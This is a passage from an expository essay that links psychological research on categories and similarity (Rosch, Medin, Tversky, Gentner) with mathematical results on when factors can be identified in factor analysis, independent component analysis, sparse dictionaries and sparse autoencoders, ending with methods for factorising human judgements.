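| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 (such as guitar) | 8.7 (such as folk guitar) |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 (such as car) | 16.8 (such as sports car) |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 (such as eagle) | 16.5 (such as bald eagle) |

For most human-made things, the large jump in shared attributes comes at the middle level, which Rosch and colleagues call basic. Body movements gave a similar result. People described one movement in common for using furniture and about 12 for using a chair, table or lamp. The researchers also report that children name things at this level first.

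The researchers had expected categories such as EAGLE to be basic, but for these students the basic category was BIRD. They wondered whether experts would differ, and Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts categorise things in their own field as quickly at the narrower level as at the basic one.

A factor model can favour a middle level of categorisation, but the level depends on which items are in the table. A block of n items sharing m properties, taken on its own, produces a factor of strength √(nm). Suppose a table has 60 pieces of furniture that share one property. Twenty of them are chairs, which share seven more properties, and five of those are kitchen chairs, which share one more. The strengths are about 7.7 for furniture, 11.8 for chairs and 2.2 for kitchen chairs. If we add 140 pieces of furniture that are not chairs, the furniture factor rises to 14.1 and becomes the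 strongest, although the chairs haven't changed. People's basic level probably doesn't change that easily.

### Unstable borders

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often contradicted their earlier answers about them.

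One loading and a noisy cut-off are enough to produce this pattern. The chance of a "yes" could be 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − θ))), where t is the item's loading, θ is the cut-off and k controls how sharp the border is. An item exactly at the cut-off then gets a "yes" half the time, so if a person answers independently in two sessions, their answers will differ half the time. For an item with a 98 per cent chance of a "yes", they will differ only about 4 per cent of the time.

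In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton found a strong threshold curve of this kind in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. He also found systematic deviations from the curve, partly because unfamiliarity and associations unrelated to membership affected the typicality ratings. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries, but their data would also fit a sharp boundary whose position people are unsure of. A factor model cannot show which is correct.

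### Prototypes and remembered examples

On prototype theory, people compare a new item with a stored summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed instead that people compare it with remembered examples, or exemplars. Robert Nosofsky generalised their model in the 1980s. In a simple version, the probability of putting item x in category A instead of B is

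P(A | x) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

where S_A is the sum of x's similarities to all the remembered members of A, and S_B is the same sum for B. The similarity of x to an exemplar at distance d is e^(−cd), with c controlling how quickly similarity declines. As *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains, if distances on separate dimensions add up, similarities multiply. Two items are then very similar only if they match on every dimension.

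Suppose a walker finds a mushroom with a red cap, white spots, a ring on the stem and a swollen base. An exemplar model compares it with each mushroom the walker remembers, and in this example each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. The walker remembers two poisonous mushrooms, one with three of these properties and one with only one, so their similarities add up to 0.2 + 0.2³ = 0.208. Two remembered edible mushrooms have two of the properties each, giving 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The chance that the walker judges the new mushroom poisonous is therefore 0.208/0.288, or about 72 per cent. A prototype model that averages each category and adds up the matches gives both categories a score of 2, so it favours neither. In four experiments, Medin and Schaffer found that the exemplar model fitted people's judgements better than models that add up separate properties.

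Typicality alone does not distinguish the two theories. An unseen prototype is close to many examples people have seen, so an exemplar model also predicts that they will classify it well. The family resemblance score x · n equals the sum of x's dot products with every member of the category, because n is the sum of their rows. If similarity is a plain dot product, comparing an item with the prototype therefore gives the same result as comparing it with all the examples, and the theories differ because the exemplar model uses an exponential instead.

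A dot product can reproduce the exponential rule if the model has factors for combinations of properties. One way is for each combination to specify values for some properties and leave the others open, which takes 3⁴ = 81 factors for four yes-or-no properties and about 3.5 billion for 20. A model needs far fewer factors if it uses them to place the items in a space and then applies the exemplar rule to the distances. But a factorisation that recovers the space does not show whether people store prototypes or examples.

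### Tversky's contrast model

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that judgements of similarity do not behave like distances. He adapted an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba was politically similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Two factors are enough to represent this pattern. If Jamaica has loadings of (1, 0) on "Caribbean" and "communist", Cuba (1, 1) and Russia (0, 1), the dot product is 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia.

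Direction is more of a problem. Tversky's contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where A and B are the sets of properties of the two items, and f measures how prominent a set of properties is. The first term counts what they share, the second what only a has, and the third what only b has. When somebody asks how similar a is to b, people focus on a, so α should be larger than β.

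In an example with invented numbers, the properties shared by North Korea and China have a total prominence of 4, those of North Korea alone 1, and those of China alone 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2 = −1. The less prominent country is therefore more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

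Tversky tested whether the order of comparison affects judgements of similarity, using 21 pairs of countries and Israeli students. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 each rated the pairs in opposite orders, and average similarity was reliably higher when the more prominent country came second. The effect also appeared when people saw two block letters in quick succession. They wrongly called the letters the same 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard letter contained the other, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent when the other letter contained the standard.

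A plain dot product cannot produce such an effect, since x · y always equals y · x. But if f adds up over separate properties, the contrast formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is a weighted dot product of the two items' properties, and the other two terms depend on one item each. The difference between the two directions of comparison is (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)), or 0.6 × 5 = 3 in the example. One extra number per item, its overall prominence, is therefore enough to capture the asymmetry.

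This correction always ranks items in a single order of prominence. If the asymmetries formed a loop, a model would need a more flexible measure, such as x · My with a non-symmetric matrix M. Word associations suggest another source of asymmetry. "Leopard" brings "tiger" to mind more often than the reverse, and a model can produce this from symmetric similarities by dividing each one by the first word's total similarity to all possible responses.

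The rating effect has not replicated reliably. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) found no reliable asymmetry with 84 students, or with 261 students and 30 new pairs. A small asymmetry appeared (4.22 against 3.97 on a nine-point scale) when each person rated both directions of a pair in succession, but seeing the two questions together may have suggested that the answers should differ. A symmetric factor model is thus a better approximation to ratings than Tversky's results imply, though Aguilar and Medin did not repeat his letter experiment.

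### Similarity, difference and context

Tversky also tested how well listed properties predict similarity. One group rated the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, and another listed the vehicles' properties. A measure of the properties each pair shared, weighted by how many people mentioned them, correlated at 0.84 with rated similarity. Adding the properties that only one vehicle in the pair had raised this to 0.87. The first measure is a dot product of the two vehicles' rows of weighted properties, so a symmetric model using only shared properties predicted the ratings nearly as well.

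The weight people give to shared and distinctive properties depends on whether they are judging similarity or difference. Of one group, 67 per cent judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. Of another group, 70 per cent judged the two Germanies more different from each other. These percentages add up to 137, but they should add up to 100 if difference were simply the opposite of similarity. Tversky argued that people knew more about the Germanies, and gave more weight to shared properties when judging similarity and to distinctive ones when judging difference. Aguilar and Medin found some support for this in the properties people listed to justify their ratings. Shared properties made up 32 per cent of those listed for similarity and 19 per cent of those listed for difference. A factor model can allow for this by changing its weights with the task,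 but someone has to specify how they change.

Tversky thought that the other options in a choice could change the weights too. When people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49 per cent picked Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, only 14 per cent picked Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. He thought that including Norway led people to group the Scandinavian countries together and Austria with Hungary.

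A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden. Norway got 26 per cent, so the total for Scandinavia fell only from 49 to 40 per cent. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated his experiments with larger samples and analyses planned in advance. They found an average effect of 4.75 per cent in people's choices. When they had people rank the options, which prevents one option from taking votes from another, the combined data showed no sign of a remaining effect. Tversky had reported that the effect persisted with ranking, but the newer evidence is stronger. A factor model can produce vote-splitting without any change in the factors if people weight them differently.

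*On the similarity of features* makes a more basic objection to Tversky's model: people identify properties partly by judging similarity, so properties cannot be fixed before the judgements they are supposed to explain. The objection applies equally to a factorisation of listed properties.

### Dimensions that people cannot separate

Most factor methods return axes, so it matters whether people also represent things along axes. In the 1970s, Wendell Garner and his colleagues timed people sorting items by one dimension while another varied. People can sort by size with little interference from shape, and Garner called such dimensions separable. They find it harder to sort colours by brightness while ignoring saturation, which is how vivid a colour is, and he called such dimensions integral.

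In similarity judgements, differences along separable dimensions often add up, while straight-line distance usually fits better for integral dimensions. Suppose two items differ by 3 on one axis and by 4 on another. The summed distance is 7 and the straight-line distance is 5. If we rotate the axes so that the whole difference lies along one of them, the summed distance drops to 5 while the straight-line distance stays at 5. Similarity judgements therefore contain information about which axes people use if they follow summed distance, but not if they follow straight-line distance.

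In an integral domain, a method may recover the distances between items but return axes that come entirely from its own constraint. The division between integral and separable domains is not completely fixed. Linda Smith and Deborah Kemler reported in 1977 that young children often group things by overall similarity, whereas older children use a single dimension.

### Explanations, goals and hidden causes

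When they set out the theory view, Murphy and Medin pointed out that any two things share endless properties. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and can be dropped. Similarity can explain why things belong to the same category only if something determines which properties count, and Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world do this. The problem never arises in a factorisation, because whoever made the data table already chose which properties to include as columns.

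Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people judge grey hair more similar to white hair than to black, but grey clouds more similar to black clouds than to white. The obvious reason is that hair turns grey and then white with age, while grey and black clouds both bring rain. A single loading for greyness cannot produce both results. Extra factors for combinations of colour and object could, but they would not explain why the judgements reverse.

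Lance Rips described to people a round object halfway in size between a US quarter and a pizza. They tended to say that it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas can vary in size and coins can't. This would mean that categorisation depends on more than similarity. However, Edward Smith and Steven Sloman found in 1994 that the two judgements differed only when people had to think aloud, so people may be able to reason this way but not usually do so.

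Lawrence Barsalou studied ad hoc categories, which people form for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, photograph albums and pets have few properties in common, but people still judge some members to be better examples than others. In 1985 he showed that closeness to an ideal predicts typicality in such categories better than resemblance to the other members does. The best food for a diet has no calories, even if most diet foods have some, and a factor for calories can express this because the ideal lies at one end of it. Things to save from a fire are harder to represent, because they should be both precious and easy to carry, and a sum of the two could rank a grand piano above a passport. People also invent these categories on the spot, so there may be no earlier data from which to learn a factor for them.

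Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors dyed and operated on until it looked and smelled like a skunk. Young children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. When the doctors turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it was now a bird feeder. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman found that even four-year-olds often infer an animal's properties from its category rather than its appearance. When they were told that a dolphin-like shark was a fish, many inferred that it breathed like other fish. Psychologists call this essentialism, the tendency to act as if members of a natural kind have a hidden nature that makes them what they are.

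Factor analysis was designed to find hidden causes, and many versions treat the factors as causes of the observed properties. Even so, a method that infers an item's loadings from its properties will give Keil's raccoon a high loading on the skunk factor. Adding a column for the animal's parents, with a large enough weight, would correct this case, but the method would still have no general way to distinguish a property that is evidence of the cause from one that someone changed directly.

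The essentialist account also has limits. In 1994, Barbara Malt asked people what proportion of various liquids was H₂O. They thought that tea contained more H₂O than swamp water did, yet they did not call tea a kind of water. Even for a substance with a well-known chemical formula, categorisation evidently depends on use and origin as well as on a hidden nature.

### Relations

In experiments published in 1993, Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner showed people pairs of pictures, such as one of a man giving food to a woman and one of a woman giving food to a squirrel. They asked what in the second picture goes with the woman in the first. People could choose the other woman, who looks like her, or the squirrel, which also receives food. People were more likely to choose by role if they had first rated how similar the two pictures were. Markman and Gentner concluded that judging similarity involves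 lining up the relations in two scenes, not only counting shared properties.

Their account also predicts that people will find it easier to list differences between a hotel and a motel than between a magazine and a kitten, because they can first match the parts and then see how the matching parts differ. Gentner and Markman confirmed this in 1994. In the contrast model, the magazine and the kitten have more distinctive properties, so the model does not explain why their differences are harder to list.

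Some categories are entirely relational. A wall, a river or a lack of money can each be a barrier, because each can block somebody trying to get somewhere. A factorisation could handle BARRIER like any other concept if the table had a column for "blocks the way", but the values in that column would depend on the traveller and the destination. Adding up factors for woman, squirrel and giving also has the "Jerry loves Paul" problem, because the sum does not record who gives what to whom. Role tags could record this, but the rule for attaching them is not part of X ≈ ZD.

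The following table sorts the findings by how much a model has to add to its factors.

| Finding | Can factors express it? | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Yes | A weighted sum of properties |
| Unstable borders | Yes | A noisy cut-off on a loading |
| Jamaica, Cuba and Russia | Yes | Dot products of loadings |
| Basic level | With additions | A way to choose the level that doesn't depend on the mix of items |
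| Influence of one close example | With additions | Similarity that declines exponentially with distance |
| Asymmetry | With additions | A prominence value for each item |
| Similarity against difference | With additions | Weights that depend on the question |
| Separable dimensions | With additions | Distances that add up along particular axes |
| Ad hoc categories | With additions | A goal that selects and combines factors on the spot |
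| Theories and essences | Not alone | Causes, and the effects of intervening on them |
| Relational similarity | Not alone | Roles, and a way to match them between scenes |

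## Mathematical results on when factors can be identified

With a few additions, factors can express many of the ways people categorise things and judge similarity. This helps recover concepts only if a method can find the right factors from the data, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it can.

### The rotation problem

Suppose we score four animals on size and ferocity, with 0 as the average, and then rotate both axes by 45 degrees. Each animal now scores (size + ferocity)/√2 on the first new axis and (ferocity − size)/√2 on the second.

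| Animal | Size | Ferocity | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Cow | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2.83 |
| Weasel | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Rabbit | −2 | −2 | −2.83 | 0 |

On the old axes, the dot product of the cow and the weasel is 2 × (−2) + (−2) × 2 = −8. On the new axes, it is 0 × 0 + (−2.83) × 2.83, which is also −8. The dot products of all other pairs, the straight-line distances and the reconstructions also stay the same. If people's wariness of an animal equals its size plus three times its ferocity, it is 8 for the tiger, 4 for the weasel, −4 for the cow and −8 for the rabbit. Weights of 2.83 and 1.41 on the new axes give the same four values.

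Fit therefore cannot show whether people think in terms of size and ferocity. Interpretability cannot show it either, because the new axes also make sense. Axis 1 is roughly how formidable an animal is, and axis 2 is how fierce it is for its size. Similarity judgements would help if people treated size and ferocity as separable dimensions and added up the differences along each.

More data may not help identify the factors. In classical factor analysis, the loadings follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, so a plot of the items is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Moran and Aragam explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) that infinitely many sets of profiles are then equally likely, however many items there are. Choosing among them requires an assumption that a rotation would violate.

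Some assumptions of this kind are little more than conventions. One, from 1956, makes the first property in the table depend only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on. The answer is then unique, but reordering the columns changes it. Psychologists often compute principal components and then apply Varimax, a rotation from 1958 that looks for factors with a few large weights and many small ones. Moran and Aragam note that this practice had no theoretical justification until 2023, when Rohe and Zeng proved that it recovers the true factors if their distribution has suitably heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

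### Independence, non-negativity and sparsity

Independent component analysis assumes that the factors are statistically independent. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that such factors can be recovered from a linear mixture, apart from their order and scale, if at most one of them follows a normal distribution. His proof relies on an older result that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is normal. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) sets out this older result.

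If the four animals are equally common, an animal's size does not help predict its ferocity. The new axes are not independent, because an animal that scores 2.83 on new axis 1 must score 0 on new axis 2. The method therefore returns size and ferocity. It would fail if large animals tended to be fiercer. Independent variables are always uncorrelated, so a method that requires independence has to replace two correlated concepts with mixtures of them.

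Non-negative matrix factorisation needs scores of zero or more, so let both scales run from 0 to 4. The cow is now at (4, 0), the weasel at (0, 4), the tiger at (4, 4) and the rabbit at (0, 0). The method has two profiles and can only add them, so it can rebuild both a cow with no ferocity and a weasel with no size only if one profile is for size alone and the other for ferocity alone. If the cow were at (4, 1) and the weasel at (1, 4), the method could tilt each profile towards the other without using negative numbers, so the answer would no longer be unique.

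David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave general conditions for a factorisation to be unique in 2003. Each factor must have a property that no other factor contributes to, a condition they called separability, and the items must include every combination of the factors. Having feathers could be such a property for a bird factor, since only birds have them, but it is harder to think of one for FURNITURE. Moran and Aragam describe a similar condition for ordinary factor analysis, in which each factor must have at least two "anchor" properties of its own. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance which properties these are.

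Sparse dictionary learning gives a different answer for the original table. It returns "formidable" and "fierce for its size", because each animal needs only one factor on these new axes but two on the old ones. Independent component analysis fits the table just as well with size and ferocity. Each answer is unique under its method's assumptions, and the table does not show which assumptions are right.

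Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which a sparse factorisation is unique. Suppose every item is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m, each multiplied by a loading. Suppose also that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, meaning that two different combinations of at most k directions never produce the same item, and that there are enough items with varied combinations and loadings. Then any other dictionary of m directions that can build each item from at most k of them has the same directions and loadings, apart from order and scale.

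If each item uses three of 20 factors, there are 1,140 possible combinations. Hillar and Sommer gave a construction with about 3.9 million items that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. If the loadings are random, four items per combination, or 4,560 in all, are enough with probability 1. In an SAE with 4,096 factors, a modest size, and 40 used at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. These conditions are sufficient, so sparse methods may well succeed with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

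In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data need not include every combination of factors, as long as, for each factor, the combinations containing it have no other factor in common. For example, suppose nine factors are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and each item uses the three factors of one row or one column. Six combinations are then enough, instead of all 84 possible sets of three, because a row and a column share only the factor where they cross. The theorem still requires many items for each combination. It allows for noise, and errors in the recovered directions grow at most in proportion to the noise.

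The result also applies when the dictionary has more entries than there are true factors. If the learner in the grid example allows for ten factors instead of nine, at least eight of the true ones still appear. With 18 or more, the result no longer guarantees that any of them will. This is a problem for SAEs, because researchers choose the number of latents without knowing how many factors there are.

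### Uniqueness for sparse autoencoders

An SAE has to learn both a dictionary of directions and an encoder that finds the loadings in a single step. Suppose the dictionary includes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, or 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions use two latents, so an encoder could learn either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved more generally, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, that for some dictionaries two encoders can be equally accurate and still activate different latents on the same inputs. So even if two SAEs learn the same dictionary, they may describe the same input differently.

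They also proved a positive result. Two SAEs will learn nearly the same directions and loadings if three conditions hold. Their reconstruction errors must be small, the combinations of active latents must be varied enough, and the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, must point in nearly perpendicular directions. In symbols, the last condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every set of loadings z on those latents, with δ small. Here the columns of D are the directions. Earlier theorems required this of all possible combinations, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only of combinations that occur in the data.

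They tested the theory by training SAEs repeatedly on artificial activations, built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. For each pair of runs, they measured what share of the latents active in either run were active in both. The share was 11 per cent for TopK, a standard design that keeps the k largest values. They then allowed negative loadings, penalised directions far from perpendicular to each other, and used an encoder that refines its output in five steps. The share rose to 99.7 per cent when the true directions were evenly spread, and to 87 per cent when they were clustered.

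The gains were much smaller on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The overlap was 40 per cent for the standard design, 63 per cent with negative loadings, and 53 per cent with the penalty as well. It was only 38 per cent with the five-step encoder, even though that version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues blame the training process rather than the encoder's design. Another possibility is that the artificial data had the structure the theory assumes and the language model's activations do not.

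Other theorems about SAEs also make strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when the true factors are so sparse that an input almost never contains more than one. Human concepts are far from this sparse, since a robin is at once an animal, a bird, small and common in gardens. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several factors per input and doesn't require knowing the total number of factors. It identifies the smallest set of factors that accounts for the data, provided that the factors are nearly perpendicular and each input contains only a limited number of them.

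### Concepts that never come apart

Human concepts are often correlated, but the theorems about sparse dictionaries can still hold in that case, which is an advantage over independent component analysis. For example, most birds fly and many flying animals are birds, but penguins don't fly and bats aren't birds. With enough such exceptions, BIRD and FLIES can be separate factors.

Nested concepts are harder to identify. Every bird is an animal, so every combination that contains BIRD also contains ANIMAL, which violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition. Nelson and colleagues' theorem does not apply either, because it requires some pairs of inputs to share only BIRD. Donoho and Stodden's conditions are also unmet, because they require some inputs to contain BIRD without ANIMAL.

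A sparse method can learn factors that don't match human concepts. Suppose the ANIMAL profile contains "breathes" and the BIRD profile contains "has feathers". A trout is then ANIMAL alone, and a robin is ANIMAL plus BIRD. We could instead put both properties in the BIRD profile and use ANIMAL only for other animals. Both versions rebuild the table equally well without negative numbers, but the second uses one factor for a robin instead of two, so a sparse method selects it. The factor we would like to call ANIMAL is then zero for robins, an effect SAE researchers call absorption.

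Some concepts apply to exactly the same things. In Quine's example, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. No factorisation could separate the two concepts using a table that records only whether an animal has each organ, just as none can separate sentiment from topic in texts where they always change together. Adding columns for blood pressure or urine might help, but someone would have to know to add them.

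### The shapes that each encoder can find

Even when two concepts do not always occur together, an SAE may miss one because the encoder does not suit that concept's shape. *Projecting Assumptions* derives this from a single description that covers several SAE designs. The encoder applies a linear step, then moves the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. In the standard ReLU design, this set contains every vector with no negative values. In a TopK design, the vectors must also have at most k nonzero values. The permitted set helps determine the region of activations in which each latent can be active.

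| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, and JumpReLU (which sets values below a learned threshold to zero) | On one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | In wedges that widen with distance from a point | Concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |

A single ReLU latent cannot pick out a concept that lies between two others on a line, such as MEDIUM-SIZED between SMALL and LARGE, or RED between orange and purple. Concepts may also need different numbers of dimensions. In some language models, a single direction separates true statements from false ones, while the days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it cannot adjust to these differences.

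*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes an alternative called SpaDE. It learns a prototype for each latent and multiplies the squared distance from the activation to each prototype by −λ. The loadings are the set of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to these values. Suppose the prototypes for small, medium and large animals are at sizes 1, 5 and 9, with λ = 0.1. An animal of size 5 has loadings of 0, 1 and 0. An animal of size 6.5 has loadings of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, so it counts as mostly medium-sized but partly large.

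On artificial clusters of points, ReLU and JumpReLU latents were poor at picking out a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others. TopK had large errors on clusters with more than k dimensions. SpaDE handled both, and Hindupur and colleagues report similar differences for an image model and for a small language model trained on artificial languages. SpaDE somewhat resembles prototype theory, because a latent is active near a central example. But it also makes assumptions, and would probably suit BIRD better than things to save from a burning house, which have no obvious centre. Hindupur and colleagues accept that there may be no single design that is best for every purpose.

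### When factors combine in complicated ways

All the methods so far combine factors by addition. The shape, colour and position of an object determine the pixels of a photograph in a much more complicated way, which makes the rotation problem worse. Learned factors are called disentangled if a change in one true factor changes only one learned factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, no method can learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data, even if the true factors are independent.

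The proof constructs a rival set of factors that would produce the same data:

1. Replace each true factor with its percentile, so that its values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the percentiles until each follows a normal distribution. The cloud of items is now round.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new variable depends on all the old ones. The cloud still looks the same.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1.

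The new variables have exactly the same distribution as the true factors, but each is a mixture of all of them. A generator that unmixed the variables before drawing each image would produce the same images with the same frequencies. Nobody can tell from the images alone which set is true, and a method that disentangles one set must fail on the other. Comon's theorem doesn't help, because it applies only to linear mixtures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that infinite data would not help either, but suitable assumptions about both the model and the data might.

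Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to see how well existing methods work in practice. They used six kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds it from them. They trained each kind on seven sets of images, with six settings for the pressure towards disentangled factors and 50 random starts for each setting. The true factors in these images, such as shape, size and position, were known.

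The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest. The researchers also chose the best setting on one set of images and tested it on another set, using a different disentanglement score. That setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 54.9 per cent of trials, hardly better than chance. Some runs separated the factors well, but there was no reliable way to tell which ones without labels.

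### Extra information

One way round the theorem is to observe another variable that changes the distribution of the factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, proves that this works under certain conditions. Suppose we also know each animal's habitat. Size and ferocity must be independent within each habitat, and their distributions must vary enough between habitats. A rotation that preserves the distribution in forests will then generally alter it in deserts, so the rival factors no longer fit both habitats. The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of animal and habitat from mismatched ones. With unlimited data, the network's hidden units recover each factor, though possibly on a stretched or reversed scale.

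Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended this approach to variational autoencoders in 2020. If there are n factors and the distribution of each has k adjustable parameters, their theorem requires at least nk + 1 sufficiently different habitats. For size and ferocity, each with its own average and spread, the minimum is five habitats. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that assuming each factor affects only some of the observed properties can also rule out the rotation.

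Interventions provide a different kind of information. Moran and Aragam describe experiments in which biologists switch off particular genes in single cells and measure the activity of many others. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for linear mixtures of factors that may cause one another, one intervention on each hidden factor is enough to recover them, and that fewer may not be. The factors therefore need not be independent. This is a large gain for studying neural networks, but not for studying concepts in people's minds, because researchers cannot intervene on those directly.

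In 2024, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues set the more modest goal of recovering particular concepts without recovering all the hidden factors. They defined a concept as a linear condition on those factors, such as a fixed value for a weighted sum of them. A method can recover the concepts if it has enough varied data sets, each selected to satisfy a concept. A data set for RED, for example, would consist mostly of pictures of red things. This goal comes closest to what people usually want from factorisation, but the method finds RED partly because a person who already had the concept chose the pictures.

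### True sources and human concepts

Most of these theorems are about recovering the factors that produced the data. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that these can be very different from the concepts people use. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by redness. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish two wavelengths that both affect a picture.

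Marconato and colleagues define alignment by comparing learned factors with a particular person's concepts. Imagine that the person has a knob for each concept and can watch the factors while turning it. The factors are aligned if they meet two conditions:

- Each factor depends on one concept. As long as that concept's knob stays still, turning the others has no effect on the factor.
- On average, the factor always rises or always falls as its own knob turns up.

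Disentanglement requires only the first condition. A factor that depended on size alone but assigned its values in a scrambled order would still be disentangled, though a person watching it would struggle to recognise it as size.

On this definition, the sparse axes for the four animals are not aligned with the concepts of someone who thinks in terms of size and ferocity, because turning either knob changes the values on both axes. They could be aligned with the concepts of someone who thinks in terms of how formidable animals are and how fierce they are for their size. The definition also detects absorption, because the factor that should represent ANIMAL drops to zero when the BIRD knob is turned on, even though the ANIMAL knob stays on.

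Alignment also rules out leakage, in which factors carry information about a concept they are not supposed to represent. Factors can match their labels and still leak. In one test, researchers used labels to train factors for the shape and size of objects in simple images, but a classifier could still use these factors to predict which corner an object was near with better-than-chance accuracy.

Strict one-to-one matching would be too demanding for some concepts, so Marconato and colleagues also allow a block of factors to match a block of concepts, if the person can follow how they correspond. For example, a person might think of an object's position as two distances, while the model represents it as a distance and an angle. Block matching seems right for integral dimensions such as brightness and saturation, which people find hard to separate.

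The general version of the definition allows concepts to affect one another. For example, people know that heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the value of the temperature concept also changes the value of the colour concept. The factors aligned with these concepts will both change in response. But the factors need not be causally linked to each other. Changing the temperature factor directly may leave the colour factor as it was, so alignment in this sense does not recover people's explanations.

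Which factors are aligned also depends on whose concepts they are meant to match. A doctor may need the concept INTRAEPITHELIAL to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to most patients. Mathematics also can't determine which transformations of a concept a person can follow, and Marconato and colleagues suggest investigating this through studies with people.

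## Factorising human judgements

The most direct way to look for factors in human concepts is to factorise people's judgements. Researchers usually collect similarity judgements, because people can compare any two things without a predefined list of properties.

### Clusters that overlap

Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie introduced additive clustering in 1979. It explains the similarity of two items by the clusters to which both belong:

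s(i, j) = c + Σₖ wₖ pᵢₖ pⱼₖ

Here pᵢₖ is 1 if item i belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the cluster's weight, and c is a constant. The method looks for the clusters and weights that best reproduce a table of similarities. When people judged how similar the digits from 0 to 9 are as numbers, the clusters included the powers of two (2, 4 and 8), the multiples of three (3, 6 and 9) and the large numbers (6 to 9). No tree of categories could contain all of these, because the powers of two and the large numbers share 8 but neither cluster contains the other.

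The sum is a version of the first term in Tversky's contrast model, which counts shared properties, except that additive clustering works out the properties from the judgements. The researcher still has to choose how many properties there are. In 2008, Danielle Navarro and Thomas Griffiths removed that choice with a Bayesian model that sets no upper limit on the number. The model gives every possible set of properties a prior probability. In this prior, each new item takes on an existing property with a probability that rises with the number of items that already have it, and it may also add a few properties of its own. Combining the prior with people's judgements gives a probability for each property, so a researcher can see which ones the data clearly support.

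### The odd-one-out task

A set of 1,854 objects has about 1.7 million pairs, compared with 45 for ten digits. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) developed a method for a set this large in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. People recruited online saw photographs of three objects, without captions, and picked the one least similar to the other two, which is the same as choosing the most similar pair. The third object provides context for the comparison. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

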